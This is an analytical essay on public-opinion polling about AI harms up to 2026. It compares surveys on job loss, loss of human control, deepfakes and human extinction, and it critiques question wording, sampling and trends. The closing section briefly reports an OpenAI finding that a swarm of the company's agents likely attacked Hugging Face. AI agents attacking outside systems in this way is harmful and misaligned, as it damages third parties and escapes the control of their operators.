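Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, eight of them advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). Zhang and Johnson reported the results on 22 June 2026 in *AI becomes a top global concern* (GZERO Media, 2026). Slightly more than a third of respondents counted the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security.

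The most common fears about AI included job displacement, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI systems. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking that puts present harms first and catastrophe last. But it is limited evidence against that ranking, because Zhang and Johnson give no percentages for these fears and don't rank them, so loss of control could have been the most common of the three or far behind the other two.

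People can also mean different things by control. "Loss of human control over advanced AI systems" is narrower than the "human control" in the Associated Press-NORC question, and closer to what the signatories of the 2023 statement feared. Still, people can fear that machines will run their lives without expecting them to kill everyone. They can also fear losing control to other people. Seismic held focus groups with one of its types, politically engaged and mostly white-collar AI users who worried about their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that these participants saw AI as part of a wider loss of control. One participant, from Illinois, complained that rich people and "tech bros" wanted to "make everything AI" for the money.

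Even with those doubts, the pattern across surveys is fairly consistent. Worry about loss of control or oversight was about as common as worry about an immediate harm in Verasight's summer 2025 survey and the Associated Press-NORC poll of 2026, and apparently in Seismic's and Public First's surveys too. In the ABC News poll, which named extinction, far fewer people worried about it than about immediate harms. Anthropic's list combined the two ideas in one item, a rogue AI destroying civilisation, which came last. So fewer people seem to worry about destruction than about loss of control. The surveys therefore best support a narrower ranking than the usual one, with extinction below job loss and loss of control somewhere near job loss.

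### Britain, its neighbours and other rich countries

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries about both jobs and extinction. The most common answer in every country was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. The share giving that answer ranged from 45 to 66 per cent and was highest in Britain and Australia. YouGov also asked respondents to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9 and 16 per cent picked robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent picked nuclear war.

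The 66 per cent and the 16 per cent are not directly comparable because the two questions measure different things. A person who thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of ending the species would leave it out of her answer if she thought nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were each more dangerous. The jobs question measured what people expect to happen to the economy, which may not trouble them personally. Only 16 to 27 per cent of people in work were worried about AI's effect on their current job. Those figures are closer to the 9 to 16 per cent, but that comparison is no more valid.

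YouGov's other questions show a divide between the four English-speaking countries and the five on the European continent:

| Answer (August 2025) | Australia, Britain, Canada, United States | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on own future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| Same worry, ages 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

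People in different countries also rank AI's harms differently. YouGov asked whether AI's impact so far had been positive or negative in 17 areas of life, and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Job security had the worst average score, but its score was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. News and media, national democracy, and dating and romance had negative scores in all nine countries. Italians and Spaniards therefore judged AI's effect on the news more harshly than its effect on jobs, although they too mostly expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. Americans put jobs first in surveys such as the Anthropic Public Record, but Italians and Spaniards did not, at least for harm already done.

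*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a similar divide in a separate nine-country survey by Mandate. Half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. When asked about AI's merits, between 41 and 45 per cent of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. Much of the difference between Europe and America may therefore be that fewer Europeans have made up their minds.

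### Rich and poor countries

The expectation of job loss extends well beyond the West. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed that year, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. The expectation was strongest in richer countries. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, around seven in ten adults or more expected job losses over the next 20 years. Far fewer in each country, around four in ten or more, expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. In some middle-income countries, about four in ten or more were unsure what AI would do to jobs.

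General attitudes to AI also vary with countries' income, though less consistently. In Public First's poll, people in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most optimistic. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that 59 per cent of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, while 52 per cent said these products made them nervous. Those shares add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent must have said both. India, despite its optimism in Public First's poll, had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country, 14 points in a year.

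India also stands out in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*. GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025, and asked how serious they considered various global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 40 per cent in both India and the United States called those dangers "very serious", compared with 39 per cent in Indonesia and South Africa, 13 per cent in China and 12 per cent in Japan.

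These figures don't follow national income, unlike Pew's figures on jobs. GlobeScan had an average of about 970 respondents per market, and if a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error for each country would be about 6 points. That is small enough to distinguish India from China, but not India from Kenya, at 34 per cent. GlobeScan's single question also doesn't show which dangers people had in mind. A young Indian who chose "very serious" might have been thinking of deepfakes, unemployment or extinction.

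### Who answers, and in what words

Online surveys reach only people who are online, and in poorer countries these people differ greatly from everyone else. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025. It used volunteer panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse other websites. In India, 39 per cent said they knew a lot about AI, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*, largely by phone and face to face. In that survey, 14 per cent of Indians had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, according to Futurism.

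Far more Indians claimed to know a lot about AI than to have heard a lot about it, most likely because Ipsos's Indian respondents were more educated and more connected than most Indians. The two questions also differ, and people may exaggerate what they know. In Pew's 2026 survey, people with more education and income in many middle-income countries were more likely to expect job losses, mainly because others were unsure. In its 2025 survey, educated adults were also more likely to be excited about AI. An online panel in such a country could therefore overstate both fear of job loss and general enthusiasm.

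Statisticians can adjust for some of this. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports that people in emerging economies were more trusting and positive about AI than people in advanced ones, even after the researchers controlled for age and education. But no adjustment can recover the opinions of people who never go online if their views differ from those of internet users of the same age and education.

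Translation causes a separate problem. A pollster can translate "concerned" into French as *préoccupé* or *inquiet*, and the second is closer to "anxious", so fewer people might agree to it. People in some countries also choose the strongest answer more readily than people in others. Both effects apply to every item on a list, so it is safer to compare how each country ranks the harms than to compare countries' percentages for one harm.

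Extinction scenarios are probably among the harder items to translate, though. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* describes a survey by Ipsos and Canadian partners and reports that confidence in AI drops when people hear terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The magazine attributes this to visions of machines beyond human control. A translator who replaces such a term with a plain description could lose that association, and the item might then rank higher or lower in one country for reasons unrelated to what people there fear.

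## Surveys that ask only about extinction

Quinnipiac University Poll found 73 per cent of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Twelve days after that survey ended, ABC News and its partners began one in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Public worry is unlikely to have halved in that time. The pollsters used different words and scales, and ABC News asked about extinction alongside other harms, while Quinnipiac asked about it separately.

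### How a harm can rank last and still worry most people

A harm can rank last and still worry most people, because its rank depends on how many people worry about the other harms. In Verasight's figures from the summer of 2025, AI dominating humans came last of five harms, but 69 per cent worried about it. When a pollster asks about each harm separately, respondents can say they worry about all of them. YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023 about nine ways the human race might end, from nuclear weapons to an alien invasion, and one in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

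Including extinction in a list of risks may also change the answers. Someone who has just rated computer hacking, which happens every day, can compare extinction with it and may see extinction as remote. Someone asked only about extinction has no such comparison, and may assume that experts take the risk seriously because a pollster is asking about it.

Naming a specific cause of extinction seems to raise the concern that polls record. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46 per cent about AI doing so. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The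 3-point gap for AI could be chance, but the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is far too large for that.

Changing the questions that come before one about extinction does not always change the result, though. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about extinction from AI straight after questions that mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and from the press, YouGov left the question about AI overtaking human intelligence out of the survey described above. It also moved the question that had mentioned the risks, which was about a pause in AI development, to after the one about extinction. Concern about extinction was 46 per cent in both surveys.

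### Four polls between June and October 2026

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the lowest figure of the year. The Argument, an online magazine where Lakshya Jain directs political data, polled 3,008 registered voters. Twenty-seven per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, though few of them ranked AI among the country's most important issues.

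In September, the news outlet Politico and the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, with 17 per cent calling it almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate.

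Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. It released the results on 30 September. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the field dates and a sample of 1,202 adults.

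| Poll | Field dates (2026) | Respondents | What they judged | Strongest answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | – | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% almost certain or significant | 63% at least moderate |
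| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction, in a list | 33% high risk | 33% high risk |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent would probably not call it likely, so they would be outside The Argument's 27 per cent. Without changing their view, they might well call the risk moderate, which would put them in Politico's 63 per cent, and they would almost certainly be at least somewhat concerned, which would put them in Quinnipiac's 73 per cent.

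Quinnipiac's wording is also the easiest to agree with. "Could" and "potentially" each weaken the claim, and something can threaten survival without ending it. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 per cent say AI "could destroy humanity one day". This describes the answers loosely, since anyone who saw a small but real risk would also agree that AI *could* do it. "One day" also sets no time limit, so it covers people whether they expect the end in ten years or a thousand.

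The strongest answers in the three autumn polls drew 37, 38 and 33 per cent, which are much closer together than the headline figures. This may be partly luck, because calling a risk "significant" is different from being "very concerned", and picking the cut-offs after seeing the results makes it easier to find agreement. But a third or slightly more of American adults is a better estimate of how many were seriously worried in the autumn of 2026 than 63 or 73 per cent.

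Worry may also have risen between June and September. Politico's interviews took place while current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone, and just after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Quinnipiac's release mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. But the wording also changed between the polls, and the population changed from registered voters to all adults. Neither the wording nor the date alone can explain the spread from 27 to 73 per cent, and these polls can't show how much each contributed. YouGov has repeated its extinction question over several years, and those results could isolate a change over time.

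Two comparisons suggest that wording has a large effect. Quinnipiac and ABC News results differed by 40 points within three weeks. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a Yahoo and YouGov poll, probably from 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". That is nearly double the share that The Argument found later. If alarm rose steadily and wording made no difference, the earlier figure should have been lower. "Somewhat likely" may account for much of the gap, since people can choose it for an event they would hesitate to call likely.

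The Yahoo poll also supports the narrower ranking suggested by the international surveys, with loss of control above extinction. Sixty-three per cent expected AI to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, while 53 per cent expected it to destroy humanity. Even so, the share who think AI will probably escape human control without destroying humanity may be quite small.

In Politico's breakdown by vote, about 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of each group called destruction almost certain. The difference came mostly from the "significant" risk answer, which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose. Trump's dismissal of the warnings had evidently not persuaded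 most of his voters that the risk was negligible.

Critics have called the extinction warnings a form of advertising. In the Politico poll, 26 per cent said that AI leaders who warn of humanity's end are trying to make their products look more powerful or important. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed what they said.

The answers a poll offers also affect what people seem to want done. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for the benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent did not know, according to Blaze Media. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would presumably accept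 a slowdown if a pollster offered one.

### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned. Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that the answers could reflect how likely people thought extinction was, how bad they thought it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture of these.

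Respondents can give opposite answers depending on whether they take "concerned" to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it. A man who thinks the chance is one in a million might say "very concerned" because everyone's death would be terrible and he does not want to sound indifferent. Another who thinks the chance is one in three might say "not very concerned" because he can do nothing about it and does not worry. Quinnipiac's question about human survival has the same defect. With either question, a reader could easily take "73 per cent concerned" to mean that 73 per cent expect a disaster or worry about it a lot, but the answers don't establish either.

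YouGov's list of nine causes allows a rough check, because respondents judged both how likely each cause was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it. The list had AI fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. YouGov published both figures for six causes:

| Possible cause (April 2023) | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
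|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Every row describes the same outcome, human extinction, yet the share of people concerned runs from 25 to 66 per cent. If most people had simply been reporting how bad extinction would be, that share would be roughly constant. The two columns are close in most rows, which suggests that judged likelihood accounts for much of the concern. It does not account for all of it, because far more people thought extinction by an act of God was likely than thought so of AI, but slightly fewer were concerned about it. Some believers may accept or even welcome an end that God brings about, and others may see no point in worrying about it.

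The check is imperfect. YouGov asked about likelihood first, then asked about concern only among people who had not called the cause impossible, so respondents may have matched their second answer to the first. The figures are also totals, which can agree even when individuals interpret the question differently. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the 46 per cent as people who said they were concerned only because that seemed the proper answer about a terrible outcome.

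Rethink Priorities tried to separate the meanings by asking about each one. In April 2023 it surveyed adults on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and analysed 2,444 responses. To estimate national figures, it modelled how answers varied with people's characteristics and adjusted for how common those characteristics are in the US population. It estimated that 9 per cent of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

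Those figures are much lower than the 44 per cent in the YouGov table, for at least two reasons. YouGov set no deadline, so it counted people who were thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer and did not count it, though some people who chose it might have answered "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale. Rethink Priorities' figure rose from 9 per cent to 22 when the deadline moved from 10 years to 50 and the scale stayed the same, so the deadline matters a good deal by itself.

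Rethink Priorities also asked how much respondents worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. Seventy-two per cent said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent said a lot or more. The question does not measure worry about extinction specifically, and Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for worry about other issues. The result does show that people can express concern when a pollster asks and still worry very little the rest of the time. The survey is also more than three years old and predates the Statement on AI Risk.

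Worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job loss and similar harms are easier to picture, and that people may think more about problems they could do something about. That would help explain why immediate harms top the lists, as would Anthropic's suggestion that these harms are more familiar. Rethink Priorities also gives a more mundane explanation, that "more harm than good" covers every bad expectation, including extinction. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

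People may also hide what they believe to avoid looking unhinged or naive. To test for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average was 18 per cent, while 9 per cent of respondents said they thought so themselves. If people guess partly from their own private views, some may have understated their fears. But respondents may instead have overestimated other people's fears, since few would have had to make such a guess before.

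### When other causes of extinction are on offer

A question about AI alone prompts respondents to consider only one catastrophe. When a poll asks which of several is most likely, few choose AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 42 per cent chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction and 4 per cent chose AI. Climate change came second, and an asteroid and a pandemic (8 per cent) also ranked ahead of AI.

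Only 4 per cent of respondents chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but 22 per cent of the same respondents said extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. At least 18 per cent of adults therefore thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction but thought another cause was more likely. The 4 per cent figure leaves them out because respondents could choose only one cause. Read alone, it would suggest that hardly anybody took the risk seriously.

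More recent American figures come from the August 2025 question that let people pick up to three causes, which YouGov (2025) put to 1,128 US adult citizens between 14 and 16 August:

- nuclear war, 55 per cent
- climate change, 34 per cent
- a pandemic, 26 per cent
- a meteor or asteroid, 22 per cent
- robots or AI, 16 per cent
- a volcano, tsunami or other extreme seismic event, 15 per cent

Most of AI's rise from 4 per cent in 2023 to 16 per cent in 2025 may be an effect of the format. The 2023 poll counted one answer per person and YouGov's 2025 poll counted several, so someone who put nuclear war first and AI third counted towards AI only in 2025. YouGov's respondents made about 208 choices for every 100 people, and about 8 per cent of these choices were AI. Unlike the 2023 list, YouGov's included the death of the bees and a zombie apocalypse, which may have encouraged some people to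 treat the question as a joke. AI rose at most modestly, and nuclear war was far ahead in both years.

Questions that list AI among other possible causes of extinction can also give the wrong impression of which party worries more about extinction from AI. In the 2025 survey, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI, and Rethink Priorities had found 6 and 3 per cent in 2023. When pollsters asked about AI alone in 2026, as in the ABC News poll, Democrats were more worried. One reason is probably climate change, which 56 per cent of Democrats but only 12 per cent of Republicans picked in 2025, leaving fewer of the Democrats' choices for AI. The parties may also have moved apart during 2026, when Trump was disparaging the warnings. The 6-point gap in 2025 is also too small to rely on by itself, because the sample included only 286 Republicans.

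Which format is better depends on what the survey is for. A government deciding how to divide a budget between nuclear, biological and AI risks needs to know how the public compares them, but the comparison is misleading as a measure of whether people take extinction from AI seriously at all.

### Harm by people and harm by autonomous agents

In its September survey, Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Two per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

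Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was among the 73 per cent concerned about human survival, at least 40 per cent of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose the agents. Some of them may fear both agents and people, but people slightly more. Others may think a threat to human survival would come from a government or a terrorist group armed with AI, which Quinnipiac's survival question does not exclude.

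Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result better supports the claim that more Americans put this danger first, because a forced choice measures how many people chose each danger and not how strongly they felt. Someone who found the two dangers almost equal counts the same as someone who thought one of them absurd. A poll published a few days earlier suggests that many people worry about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, well above the 33 per cent who put autonomous agents first in the Quinnipiac poll.

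"People using AI to harm humanity" is also a broad description that could cover a scam that empties a pensioner's bank account, fake news before an election, or a virus that an extremist designs with a chatbot's help. Some of those harms are happening now and others would be catastrophes, so the 52 per cent does not measure concern about immediate harms alone, and comparing it with the 33 per cent does not show whether people worry more about present harms than about extinction.

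Quinnipiac's survey also found that 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 20 points fewer than were concerned about human survival. The two questions set very different standards, so the gap doesn't necessarily reverse the usual ranking, in which daily harm worries more people than a remote catastrophe. To agree that AI will do more harm than good, a respondent has to weigh the harm against every benefit, whereas a concern about survival needs no such comparison. Someone could find a chatbot useful every day and expect it to remain so, while worrying at least a little about what its successors might do.

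## The same question asked year after year

The 63, 73 and 33 per cent that pollsters reported in the autumn of 2026 cannot show whether worry about extinction was rising, because each figure comes from a different question. To measure a change, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question, in the same words, at least twice. Our World in Data's *Data update* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare. It counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources, one on workers' fear of automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence. YouGov has also repeated its question about extinction since 2023.

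### Worry about extinction since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked on 3 April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a halt to AI development, and again that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result from the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported two more from spring and summer 2025. The last row of the table comes from a YouGov survey in spring 2026.

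| Interview dates | US respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% |

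Concern fell by about ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose by nine points by the spring of 2026. A chart that starts in December 2024 therefore shows a rise, but one that starts in April 2023 shows no overall rise. The 2023 readings may also be a misleadingly high baseline, because pollsters tend to add a question about a danger when people are already talking about it, and YouGov added this one while the open letter was in the news.

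The smaller polls have margins of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is about 5.5 points. The rise from 36 to 43 per cent is larger than that, but the rise from 43 to 45 is not. The share who were *very* concerned was between 16 and 19 per cent in all five polls that reported it separately, and it had not grown by April 2026, after three years of news about AI.

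The wording stayed the same, but the rest of the questionnaire changed. The question followed two others on 3 April 2023 and at least 29 in the 2026 survey, including a list of harms such as deepfakes, surveillance and weapons. The additional questions might have pushed the answers up or down, although changing the preceding questions within April 2023 made no difference. YouGov's 41 per cent from early 2026 does not belong in the series because that question was about any technology. Including it would create a dip and recovery within about five weeks because of the different wording.

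The national totals hide a large rise in concern among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in the new figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds about 5 points to the national figure. Provided moderates had not moved, that would raise it from the 43 or 46 per cent of 2023 to between 47 and 50 per cent. This would be at most 5 points above the April 2026 figure, which is within the margin of error for the difference. The split is therefore good evidence that liberals changed, but much weaker evidence of a national surge.

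Liberals also became more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center asks every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned rose from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in June 2026, almost exactly the rise that YouGov found for extinction. A September 2026 Associated Press poll, described by Common Dreams, found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

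The share of conservative Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell 14 points, while conservatives' worry about extinction did not change. The groups are not identical, since some conservatives are independents. Still, many people on the right seem to have grown more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less worried that it could cause human extinction.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

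Pew has also repeated a question about jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 per cent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Pew interviewed 3,488 people for the 2026 figure, from 22 to 28 June. Among age groups, the share rose most for adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent. Nearly all of the national rise came from Democrats, whose share rose from 58 to 75 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 68 per cent.

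The Quinnipiac University Poll found a faster change. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in its poll of 3 to 7 April 2025 to 70 per cent in its poll of 19 to 23 March 2026. The share expecting an increase fell from 13 per cent to 7 per cent.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, covers a longer period and shows less change. The share of respondents who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years was 75 per cent before 2025, 73 per cent in 2025 and 79 per cent in 2026. Most were already pessimistic before 2025, and the 2026 share was only 4 points higher.

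People are much less worried about their own jobs. In April 2025, 21 per cent of employed people told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, about the same as in May 2023. In March 2026 it was 30 per cent. The published margin of error for the April 2025 poll leaves out the design effect, while the one for March 2026 includes it. If the design effect was the same both times, the margin on the difference is about 6 points, so the 9-point rise is probably real.

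The share of employed people who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or salary cut barely moved. It was 35 per cent in July 2023, 35 in March 2024, 34 in August 2024, 35 in June 2025 and 36 in spring 2026. One reason may be that a cut in hours was always easier to imagine than a job becoming obsolete, so more people were worried from the start. Another may be that the samples were too small to show a change. Only about 500 of the 1,099 people in the last survey had jobs, so the margin of error on a difference between two such surveys is nearly 8 points. A true rise of about 5 points would be consistent with both pollsters' results.

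The question about people's own industry produced the least steady results. In August 2024, 48 per cent of employed Americans told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry. In June 2025, 31 per cent said so, and in spring 2026, 41 per cent. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, and nothing in the other job series matches the 17-point fall.

In the spring 2026 survey, people were also less worried about their own work than about the national job market. Sixty-four per cent of all respondents expected fewer jobs in the United States. Among employed people, 41 per cent expected fewer in their own industry and 36 per cent were concerned about their own job, hours or salary. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, says that people "seem more willing to predict a tougher market" than to imagine losing out themselves.

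That need not be self-deception. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everybody who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten workers who thought their own jobs were safe. Seventy-four per cent of people also told YouGov that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or salary because of AI, and 2 per cent said it had happened to them. People evidently worry about harm to the labour market without having suffered a loss themselves, which counts somewhat against the view that slow-building harms go unnoticed. But people who expect a harm to happen mostly to others notice it less fully, as with dependency on AI, which worried the heaviest users least.

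### A short record on misinformation

Misinformation ranks near the top of most lists of AI worries, but the closest thing to a trend comes from one item in YouGov's list of harms, on misleading video and audio deepfakes, which YouGov has asked about three times in just over a year. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information, but in March 2026 it asked instead about rules for political advertisements and people's ability to spot a fake.

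The deepfake item sits beside three that describe slow-building harms, and YouGov repeated those too. These are the shares who were very concerned:

| Harm | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| More human dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

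Concern about all four harms rose by 5 points in three months and then stopped rising. Americans probably became gloomier about AI as a whole, or the June sample happened to include more worried people, since four separate concerns are unlikely to grow at the same speed. Each rise on its own could also be due to chance. In the 2026 survey, YouGov showed each person a random 10 of the 15 harms, so only about 730 people rated each one.

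### Whether extinction gained on job loss

The year to spring 2026 is the best period for a comparison, because most of these series have a reading at each end. Rises in percentage points can mislead, because a share that already stands at 73 per cent has less room to rise than a smaller one. The last column below therefore divides each rise by the share of people who did not give that answer the first time.

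| Question | First reading | Second reading | Rise | Rise as a share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37%, March 2025 | 45%, spring 2026 | 8 points | 13% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | 14 points | 32% |
| AI will reduce US jobs (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 | 6 points | 22% |
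| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64%, 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | 7 points | 19% |
| Concerned about own job (Quinnipiac, employed people) | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 | 9 points | 11% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes (YouGov) | 58%, March 2025 | 63%, spring 2026 | 5 points | 12% |

On these figures, worry about extinction rose no more than the expectation of job loss, and about as much as worry about one's own job and about deepfakes. The comparison is rough because the general questions about jobs ask for a prediction while the extinction question asks about a feeling, and nobody knows how to convert points on one into points on the other.

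A different starting date can also reverse the result. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, worry about extinction rose by 9 points, while the share of workers expecting job losses in their own industry was 7 points lower than in August 2024. I would put little weight on these two series as evidence that worry about extinction is overtaking worry about jobs, because the August 2024 figure looks unusually high beside later readings.

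YouGov has asked people in Britain more than once what comes to mind first when the topic of AI arises. Its *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, reports that 18 per cent thought first of risks to humanity's survival and 50 per cent of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures were essentially the same as the last time YouGov asked, despite headlines full of apocalyptic warnings.

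Concern about extinction and concern about job loss both rose in the year to spring 2026, but not in the year before, when workers grew less pessimistic about their industries while concern about extinction was starting to recover. Concern about extinction has followed the public's general opinion of AI more closely. The share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, then levelled off at 46 per cent in spring 2026, much like the extinction series. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good also fell and recovered, from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 in 2025 and 39 in 2026. CBS News found a similar pattern among individuals in September 2026, when people who thought AI was poised to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

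### The incidents of July and the warnings of September

Two events in 2026 are obvious possible reasons for the increased alarm. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that a swarm of the company's agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in mid-July. Anthropic's employees and its chief executive issued their warnings in September.

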